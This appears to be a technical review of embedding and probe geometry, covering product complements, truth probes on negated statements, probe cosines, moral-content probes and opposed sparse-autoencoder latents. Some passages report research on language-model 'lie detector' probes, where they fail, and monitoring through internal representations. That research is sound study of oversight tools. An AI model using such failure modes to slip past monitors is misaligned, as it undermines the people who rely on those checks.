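A cable scores 1 as the next purchase after a television, the highest score possible for vectors of length 1. Yet the context vectors of the two products have a cosine of 0, and so do their target vectors. A rival television with the same context and target vectors as the first would have a cosine of 1 with it, but would score 0 as the next purchase.

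The scores also depend on direction. People who have just bought a television often need a cable, but buying a cable is a poor reason to buy a television, and the score from cable to television in this example is −1. An ordinary cosine can't represent this difference, and neither can Budel and Kitsak's link probability, because it combines both cross-distances.

Xu and Ruan also overstate when they say that dot products within one set of vectors are inherently transitive. Vectors at 0, 50 and 100 degrees have cosines of 0.64 between neighbours but −0.17 between the first and the last. As with the locks, the first and last are guaranteed to be similar only if the cosines between neighbours are high.

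Learning such scores from purchases is difficult because most items bought together are unrelated. Xu and Ruan describe a customer who buys an Xbox, games, a T-shirt, a toothbrush, a pencil and a notepad on the same day. Of the 15 possible pairs, only two are complementary, the Xbox with the games and the pencil with the notepad. Their model therefore has a separate term for each customer's tastes, so that it doesn't have to attribute every joint purchase to a fit between products.

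Word embeddings often have two sets of vectors as well. GloVe learns a target vector and a context vector for each word, and uses the dot product of one word's target vector and another's context vector to model how often the second word occurs near the first. Comparing two target vectors mainly finds words that occur in similar contexts, such as *hot* and *cold*. Comparing a target vector with a context vector makes more sense for finding words that occur together, such as *hot* and *water*.

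The queries and keys of an attention head are also different kinds of vectors, so a head can connect two tokens whose activations have low cosine similarity. Similarly, latents that matter because they act together need not have similar decoder directions.

### Embeddings that put complements together

Complements can also be close in an ordinary embedding if they appear together in the training data. Kumar, Eckles and Aral (2020), in *Scalable bundling via dense product embeddings*, used six months of records from a large US online retailer to train two embeddings of the same 35,000 products. They trained one on products that customers bought together, and the other on products that customers viewed in the same session but did not buy together. The training method was much like word2vec's, with baskets in place of sentences, and it used no product names, descriptions or categories.

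In the purchase embedding, the nearest neighbours of organic potatoes included organic celery, grape tomatoes and green peppers. In the viewing embedding, they were golden, red and sweet potatoes. Hummus was close to baby carrots, Greek yogurt and mandarins in the purchase embedding, and to other kinds of hummus in the viewing embedding. The products were the same, so the difference came from the training objectives. Kumar and colleagues therefore score complements by their cosine in the purchase embedding and substitutes by their cosine in the viewing embedding.

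The purchase cosine measures complementarity only indirectly. Each product has an input vector and an output vector, and when people buy two products together, training raises the dot product of one's input vector with the other's output vector. But the cosine compares two vectors from the same set, which are similar when the products appear in similar baskets. Many substitutes also appear in similar baskets. The top five "complements" of the hummus include another pack of hummus from the same brand, and one dish soap is listed as both a complement and a substitute of another.

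Training doesn't fully determine these cosines either, because a change to all the output vectors can cancel a change to all the input vectors, much as in the recommender systems that Steck and colleagues studied.

Kumar and colleagues used the scores to design discounted bundles of two products. The table gives their examples, along with averages for the bundles that shoppers saw.

| How they chose the pair | Example | Purchase cosine | Viewing cosine | Earlier co-purchase rate |
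|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most often bought together | Toothpaste and toothbrush | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.58% |
| Complements from different categories | Toothpaste and mouthwash | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.22% |
| Complements from different departments | Toothpaste and night cream | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.06% |
| Likely substitutes | Two flavours of toothpaste | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42% |

Likely substitutes had the same average purchase cosine as the pairs that customers bought together most often. This reflects real purchases, because people do buy two flavours at once, and they had bought these substitutes together more often than the complements from different categories. The purchase embedding learned which products belong in the same kinds of basket, whether or not they are useful together. The viewing cosine, which is 0.74 for the likely substitutes and 0.38 for the complements from different categories, helps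 to tell the two groups apart.

In a two-month field experiment, the retailer randomly assigned shoppers who viewed a product to one of its four bundles. Shoppers added a bundle to their cart in 0.8% of 356,368 views. Kumar and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predicted which bundles succeeded.

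## Truth probes tested on negated statements

A truth probe learns its direction from statements labelled true or false, so the direction depends on whatever separates the two groups. If the true statements share some other property that the false ones lack, the probe can learn to detect that property instead of truth. Negation is a simple test of this, because adding *not* to a true statement makes it false but leaves nearly all its words the same.

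### Probes that get negations backwards

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt truth probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell. These are small neural networks that use an activation from a language model, here LLaMA 30B, to classify a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann left one topic out of the training data, then tested the probes on plain and negated statements about that topic. In a second test, they added the missing topic's plain statements and another topic's negated statements to the training data. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

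| Layer | Facts, plain | Facts, negated | Facts, negated, after extra training | Companies, plain | Companies, negated | Companies, negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| Last | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Five of the six probes without extra training scored lower. A probe that is right 37% of the time would be right 63% of the time if we reversed its answers, so it has picked up a property that adding *not* doesn't change.

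Adding negated statements to the training data helped less than one might expect. But for the test on facts, only 550 were added to more than 16,000 plain statements, so the probes could do well in training while largely ignoring negation.

### Opposed, perpendicular and aligned directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined how the directions for plain and negated statements relate. They wrote simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the same statements with *not*. They also wrote 1,980 statements each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers between 51 and 99. They ran these through three LLaMA-2 models and took the activation at the full stop. After subtracting each dataset's mean, they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance.

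In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed separate groups, but the direction from false to true was not always the same.

| Statements | Model and layer | Directions from false to true |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | 13B, early layers | Opposite |
| Cities, plain and negated | 13B, layer 12 | Roughly at right angles |
| Cities, plain and negated | 13B, later layers | Aligned |
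| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 13B, layer 15 | Opposite |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 70B | Aligned |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number statements clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the token *eighty*.

Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that the model represents both truth and a feature they call "close association", which depends on whether the city and country belong together, as Beijing and China do. The two features always agree in plain statements and always disagree in negated ones, since "Beijing is not in China" is false although Beijing and China belong together. For the number statements, a feature for whether the first number is larger would likewise agree with truth in one kind of statement and disagree in the other.

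A small model shows how this produces all three angles. Suppose that the activation for a statement is

h = m + t g + s a

where m is the mean, g is the truth direction and a is the association direction. The number t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. In plain statements s = t, so the average true statement minus the average false one is 2(g + a). In negated statements s = −t, and the difference is 2(g − a). If g and a are at right angles, the cosine between the two differences is

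(|g|² − |a|²) / (|g|² + |a|²)

which is the formula for *hot* and *cold* in the section on opposite words. With |g| = 1 and |a| = 3 the cosine is −0.8, with equal lengths it is 0, and with |g| = 3 and |a| = 1 it is 0.8. The truth direction g is the same in all three cases. A right angle between the two differences therefore doesn't mean that the model has unrelated representations of truth for plain and negated statements.

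A possible remedy also follows from the formula, since adding the two differences cancels a and leaves only g. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number statement were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The second feature could also be how probable a text is. In the 70B model, truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. The second correlation is negative because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained further probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes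 must detect something other than probability.

### Truth and polarity

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. A general truth direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain *not*. A polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statements are negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes and revises this account.

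These directions correspond to g and a. On city statements, "true if plain, false if negated" is the same as "the city and country belong together", so the polarity-dependent direction could just encode association. It can't just encode the presence of *not*, because within each dataset either every statement contains *not* or none does, so such a direction would not separate true statements from false ones.

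Bürger and colleagues examined a single layer, whereas Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 for perfect separation with the wrong sign.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. If we substitute these percentages for |a|²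 and |g|² in the formula, the cosine is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. After layer 12, the general direction explained more of the variance than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

Depth can't fully explain the failures, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in some of the last layers of their model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failures come more from the language model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned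 Llama-3.1-70B. But Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that "worked" may have done only slightly better than chance.

Instruction tuning also made a difference in *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied OLMo 2 and Apertus before and after further training. In the original models, a probe trained on plain statements scored false negations higher on average than true ones. The true-minus-false gap was −1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning on example answers, it was +0.69 and +3.05. Separate probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in the original models, even though these models answered "False" to nearly everything when asked.

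Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model that only predicts text would represent truth: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so recognising which kind of text it is reading helps the model predict what comes next. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer model, which first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones.

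Probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on city statements also did poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers by the same character. The paper recommends, as Marks and Tegmark do, training data in which truth is not correlated with other properties.

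### How covariance changes the angle between probes

The angles in Marks and Tegmark's plots show how activations differ between true and false statements. The angle between two probes' weight vectors measures something different, because a probe's weights also depend on variation unrelated to its concept.

Linear discriminant analysis makes this explicit. If both groups have a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ and their means differ by δ, the best linear probe has the weights

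w = Σ⁻¹δ

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction under these conditions, given unlimited data.

Consider activations with two coordinates, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.9 between them. Suppose that concept A shifts the mean by (1, 0) and concept B shifts it by (0, 1). These shifts are at right angles. The inverse of the covariance matrix has 1/0.19 = 5.3 on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19 = −4.7 elsewhere, so the weights are

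w_A = (5.3, −4.7) and w_B = (−4.7, 5.3)

and their cosine is −1.8/1.81 = −0.99. The two concepts change the activations independently, but their probes point in almost exactly opposite directions.

The negative weights cancel noise. The two coordinates mostly rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to either concept, so the probe for A subtracts most of the second coordinate from the first. This raises its AUROC from 0.76, with the weights (1, 0), to 0.95. Both probes are accurate, but a researcher who looked only at the angle between them might conclude that A and B are opposites.

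*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern, following a distinction from Haufe and colleagues' 2014 neuroimaging work. The filter is the best direction for reading a concept, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The two can differ greatly in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the corresponding pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99 with the pattern. The weights also varied more with the training data. The study trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, and the two least similar weight vectors had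 a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means.

Marks and Tegmark found that the choice matters when changing a model's answers. They added or subtracted a truth direction while the model judged statements about Spanish words. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model judged false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or judged true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

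| Model | Training statements | Effect | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Cities | False to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 13B | Cities | True to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 13B | Cities and their negations | False to true | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 13B | Cities and their negations | True to false | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70B | Cities | False to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 70B | Cities | True to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

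The two kinds of probe classified these statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not indicate which direction would have the larger effect. A large effect also does not prove that a direction represents truth. In the 13B model, the difference of means between likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it classified true and false statements poorly.

### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

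The cosine of −0.99 in the example with A and B does contain some information, since the probe for A gets nearly everything backwards on concept B, with an AUROC of 0.07. But the ordinary cosine between weight vectors can also be misleading. Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 1 and 0.0001. Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, yet they give nearly the same score to every input because the second coordinate hardly varies.

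A covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, avoids this error:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes equals the correlation between their scores. For the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), it is 0.98. It also stays the same under the changes of coordinates that make ordinary cosines arbitrary in equivalent classifiers.

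The weighted cosine should predict transfer because of how the probe for A performs on concept B. The probe separates B's two groups by w_A·δ_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A) standard deviations. Since δ_B = Σw_B, this equals cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) times the separation that B's own best probe achieves. In the example with A and B, the weighted cosine is −0.9 and B's own probe separates the groups by 2.29 standard deviations, so the probe for A separates them by −2.06.

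*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the weighted and ordinary cosines on truth probes for different kinds of statement. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Depending on the condition, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%, while the weighted cosine always explained at least 95%. The activations had 8,192 numbers but effectively fewer than 100 dimensions, so most entries in a weight vector could have little influence on the probe's answers. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same contrast in eight combinations of models, layers and kinds of concept. The relationship held even for data constructed to violate the assumption of normal distributions.

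Poulis and colleagues found low cosines between truth probes for bare statements and truth probes for the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple statements about cities, the probes were almost perpendicular in some layers. But for plain and negated city statements, transfer from the bare format to the question format dropped sharply only in particular layers, so a low cosine did not reliably indicate that transfer would fail.

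*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it tests transfer. Probes did much worse on a new task even after training on all the other tasks together. Restricting the new task's probe to combinations of the other tasks' probes gave similarly poor results, so those probes largely lacked the direction the new task needed. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models. Most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31. These directions came from contrasting activations, but they could still share a truth component despite their low cosines, as the example of g and a shows.

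### Probes for synonyms, antonyms and categories

Probes can also detect relations between words. Diera and Scherp trained probes on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to detect synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (a more general term, such as *animal* for *dog*) and hyponymy (a more specific one, such as *beagle* for *dog*). They took 1,000 pairs for each relation from WordNet, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". No word occurred in both the training and test data. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best layer. Guessing among the five classes would score 20%.

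| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyponymy | 58 | 64 | 84 |
| Hypernymy | 54 | 56 | 75 |
| Synonymy | 49 | 54 | 74 |
| Unrelated | 55 | 68 | 93 |

Antonymy was the easiest relation for a linear probe to recover in every model, and synonymy was the hardest. Probes can recover these relations even though cosines between the words' activations barely distinguish synonyms from antonyms in most layers, as described in the section on opposite words.

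To test whether the probes had learned which word is more general, Diera and Scherp also reversed the words in each hypernym and hyponym sentence and swapped the two labels. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points on hypernymy but by 24 to 29 on hyponymy, where Llama's fell from 89% to 65%. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer to both versions of a pair and get at most one right, so its accuracies on the original and reversed sentences couldn't add up to more than 100%. Llama's hyponymy accuracies add up to 154%, which suggests that its activations do encode word order, although the best layer often differed between the two tests.

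To find out what the probes relied on, Diera and Scherp changed the activations of the SAE latents with the largest probe weights. In Llama, they used 256 latents for each relation. Inserting the antonymy latents into unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them from antonym pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 62% of cases. For synonymy, the figures were 66 percentage points and 24%. Randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect, but in the two smaller models even the selected latents had weak or unstable effects. These measurements concern the probe's answers, so they don't show that Llama uses the same latents when it generates text.

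Diera and Scherp did not compare the weight vectors for the five labels. Their probe is a softmax classifier, so the cosines between these vectors could change without affecting any of its predictions.

### Six probes for moral content

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, draws conclusions from the angles between probes. Moral Foundations Theory, from moral psychology, divides moral concerns into six kinds: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on activations from OLMo-2 1B to distinguish moral sentences from neutral sentences with similar wording. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. In layer 7, the cosines between the six probes' weight vectors ranged from 0.19 to 0.33, with a mean of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents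 the six foundations as distinct but related, with a shared moral component.

Each probe had only 16 test sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. More importantly, the probes separated moral from neutral sentences, not care from fairness, so a single detector of moral content could score 100% on all six tests. The evidence for distinct foundations must therefore come from the angles, and two control experiments show how much the angles depend on the choice of neutral sentences.

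| Six concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | A matched sentence for each example | 0.26 |
| Non-moral, such as tense and topic | A matched sentence for each example | 0.013 |
| Non-moral | The same 40 sentences for all six | 0.53 |

The non-moral probes also reached 100% accuracy in both experiments, so equally accurate probes can have very different angles between them. For differences of means, subtracting the same neutral mean from every concept explains the high value in the last row. If the six concept means and the neutral mean all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the subtraction gives every pair of concepts a cosine of 0.5, even though the concepts have nothing in common.

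The value of 0.013 is the best evidence for a shared moral component, because the probes that produced it differed from the moral ones only in their concepts. But the component might be emotional rather than moral, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not run the control needed to separate the two.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The angles did not show this division, but the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways.

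The size of the cosines also depends on the method. With 64 training sentences and 2,048 weights, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the probe uses. In the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.22 for the probes' weights and 0.41 for differences of means. The cosines between the two methods' directions for the same foundation were only about 0.7.

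Reblitz-Richardson also computed difference-of-means directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated. Each moral foundation's direction had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation from the original sentences. By this method, directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 within the original dataset and 0.62 within the new scenarios. Directions were therefore more similar when they came from the same set of texts than when they represented the same foundation.

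## Opposed features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contain pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine close to −1, but these opposite directions do not always represent opposite concepts. Two AI judges compared the texts that activate the latents in such pairs and found most of the pairs unrelated. Some pairs do represent different parts of one scale, as latents for high and low pressure would.

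### Two latents for one axis

A standard SAE rebuilds an activation by adding decoder directions to a constant, and the strengths of its latents can't be negative. Suppose a model represents temperature along a direction h, with 3h for scalding water and −2h for cold water. A latent with decoder direction h can supply 3h but not −2h, so the SAE needs a second latent with decoder direction −h. The cosine similarity between the two decoder directions is −1, and in this case the latents do represent opposite concepts.

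One latent could cover the whole axis if the constant contained −2h. Its strength would then be 0 for cold water, 5 for scalding water, and 2 for every text unrelated to temperature. But training discourages latents from being active so often.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that three common types of SAE share this restriction. They differ in how they treat u, the number the encoder computes for each latent. A ReLU SAE subtracts a threshold from u and replaces negative results with 0. A JumpReLU SAE keeps u unchanged if it reaches a threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values of u.

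Each rule solves a small minimisation problem. For JumpReLU, keeping a latent active adds a penalty λ, while setting its strength to 0 instead of u adds an error of u²/2. Keeping u is therefore worthwhile if u²/2 is at least λ, which for positive u means u is at least √(2λ). Since u² is the same for 5 and −5, keeping −5 is just as worthwhile. The SAE discards it only because a separate rule forbids negative strengths.

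AbsTopK (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2026) drops that rule and keeps the k values with the largest absolute values. If the encoder computes (2, −5, 1, 3) and k is 2, TopK keeps 2 and 3, whereas AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. A latent can therefore add or subtract its decoder direction. In the paper's example, latent 15741 is positive on *man* and negative on *woman* in otherwise identical sentences.

### What AbsTopK improved

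Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on four language models and used the SAEs to steer the two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general knowledge with MMLU, a set of exam questions. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the MMLU score from 77.3 to 75.9. Steering with TopK gave a safety score of 78.2 and an MMLU score of 75.2.

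AbsTopK roughly matched a difference of means, which requires labelled examples. The difference of means scored 80.6 and 75.8. In the three other settings, it scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK on safety, but AbsTopK's MMLU scores were equal or slightly higher in all four.

They also compared the SAEs on six other tasks, at two layers of each model. AbsTopK scored best in 40 of the 48 comparisons, including all 16 on two of the tasks, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and measures how well deleting latents stops the classifier from relying on gender. A later study of signed latents left out both tasks because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. On the remaining four tasks, AbsTopK scored best in 24 of 32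 comparisons.

None of these scores shows whether the two sides of a typical latent are opposites. A latent that takes both positive and negative values can represent two features, so it could improve an SAE even if those features are unrelated.

### Why a network may store unrelated features in opposite directions

Placing unrelated features in opposite directions can help a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of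 a pentagon.

The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, which gives the features the directions 1 and −1. It rebuilds x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | Stored number h | Rebuilt x₁ | Rebuilt x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

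When only x₁ is active, it lowers the reading for x₂ to −1. This effect of one feature on another's reading is called interference, and the ReLU removes it here by setting the negative reading to zero. The method fails only in the last row, where both features are active and cancel each other out.

Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Both are active with probability p², and the squared error is 2 when they are, so the average error is 2p². The network could instead store only x₁ and always output the average value for x₂, with an average error of p(1 − p). Storing both features gives a lower average error if 2p² < p(1 − p), which holds when p is below one third. If the features are never active together, storing them in opposite directions adds no error.

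*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the same distinction in general terms, reporting that toy models tolerate interference between features that are active at different times but avoid it between features that are active together. The features' meanings matter only because they affect when the features are active. Interference between features for Java code and baseball would do little harm, since the two are rarely active together. Interference between features for *hot* and *cold* may do more harm, since opposites often appear in the same sentence, although they can't both be the current word.

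A pentagon is harder for the network. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature raises its neighbours' readings. A ReLU alone doesn't remove this positive interference, so the network also has to subtract a constant from each reading. The other pairs have a cosine of −0.81, although nothing about the five features makes some pairs more opposed than others.

### A blinded test for opposites

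In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested how often the two sides of a signed latent are opposites. They designed an SAE whose latents are positive above one threshold, negative below another and zero in between. They trained it on activations from three places in the middle of each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

The signed SAE with 16,384 latents reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard SAE with 32,768. The standard SAE was a gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The signed SAE therefore needed only half as many latents, but it could have achieved this by combining unrelated features.

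Wieciech and colleagues calculated what such sharing costs. Suppose that u and v are the directions of two features, with length 1 and a cosine of c that is zero or negative, and that they are equally common but never active together. The best single direction for both lies along u − v. It captures a fraction (1 − c)/2 of each feature's squared length, so the loss is

1 − (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

The loss is 0 for c = −1, 0.25 for c = −0.5 and 0.5 for c = 0, so training favours pairing features that already point in opposite directions. The loss doesn't depend on what the features mean. If the network has stored Java and baseball in opposite directions, a signed latent can therefore represent both perfectly.

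For the test, they drew 25 latents that were active on both sides from each of the six combinations of model and place. They showed each side of a latent as 12 text snippets with the activating token highlighted, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random. Two AI models judged the snippets without being told which kind of latent or pair they came from. The models described each side and then chose one of four verdicts: coherent opposition, same subject without opposition, unrelated, or unclear.

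The judges reached a consensus on 135 cases and found coherent opposition in 2 of them (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%). They found it in 0% of random pairings of sides from different latents, which is not significantly lower. The table shows how often the judges called the two sides unrelated.

| What the judges compared | Number | Called unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides of a signed latent | 150 | 64% |
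| Random sides of different signed latents | 30 | 65% |
| The two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Two nearly antipodal latents from a gated SAE | 30 | 63% |

Almost two thirds of the nearly antipodal pairs seemed unrelated, about the same proportion as among random pairs. A cosine close to −1 between two latents was therefore poor evidence that they had opposite meanings, or any relation the judges could name.

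Both judges recognised the opposition in all four test items where it was obvious. But they often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In another 12 items, both sets of snippets came from the same side of one latent, and the judges called only 75% of these related. They probably missed some real relations in the main test too, but opposition could be common only if they had missed nearly all of them.

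A more serious limitation is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the signed latents, or 54 of 150. Judges can't recognise an opposition between two sides they can't describe. But even among those 54 latents, two oppositions would still be only about 4%.

Each of the other groups had only 30 items, so modest differences between them could also go unnoticed. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and about 64 latents were active at a time, so larger models or other settings might give different results.

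These findings are compatible with the man and woman example, because Zhu and colleagues used different models and settings. But that example is a single latent, and when Wieciech and colleagues trained AbsTopK themselves, most of the latents they sampled looked like unrelated features sharing a direction. They did find a few convincing axes. One latent was positive for one kind of noun and negative for another, and both judges independently described the contrast as concrete, countable things against abstract plurals.

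AbsTopK's advantage in reconstructing activations also appears only in some comparisons. On one set of Pythia-1B activations, it explained 67% of the variance, compared with 71% for the gated SAE and 74% for the new signed SAE.

### A dial with two ends

The two sides of a signed latent seldom had opposite meanings, but they usually had opposite effects on next-token probabilities. Wieciech and colleagues set 146 of the signed latents to seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and measured the change in the probability of every possible next token. They then correlated the changes at the two extremes across the vocabulary and reversed the sign, so a score of 1 means the two ends have exactly opposite effects and −1 means they have the same effect.

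| What they changed | Score |
|---|---|
| One signed latent | 0.83 on average |
| One AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| A random direction, with changes of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Two nearly antipodal latents, driven in opposition | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The average for signed latents includes values between 0.92 and 0.97 at the three places in Pythia-1B, but a value of only 0.52 for the attention output of SmolLM3-3B.

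Part of this result follows from calculus. If the change is small enough, adding −d to the input of any smooth function has the opposite effect to adding d, whatever d represents. Random directions scored low, so the changes here were too large for this alone to guarantee a high score. Still, two directions can have opposite effects even if their meanings are unrelated. For example, a latent shared by Java and baseball could make Java words more likely and baseball words less likely when pushed one way, and do the reverse when pushed the other way.

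The failure of the nearly antipodal pairs is harder to explain. If their decoder directions were exactly opposite, the two latents would move the activation back and forth along one line, as a signed latent does. The pairs may have failed because their directions are not exactly opposite. As with *hot* and *cold*, we can write the two directions as c + d and c − d. At a cosine of −0.8, the shared part c is still a third as long as d, so activating either latent also moves the activation along c. If the model is much more sensitive to c than to d, the two latents will have similar effects. Whatever the reason, researchers can't assume that two latents with a strongly negative cosine undo each other.

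### Opposite pairs that are almost always active

The evidence for genuine axes is stronger among dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and in SAEs they trained themselves.

Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score. They compared it with every other latent, multiplying the cosine between the two encoder directions, which determine when the latents are active, by the cosine between the two decoder directions. The score is the largest product. If both cosines are −0.96, the product is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

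The dense latents in these pairs reflect something in the model's activations and are not just a by-product of training the SAE. Sun and colleagues took the activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed all the directions that the dense latents used. An SAE trained on what was left learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

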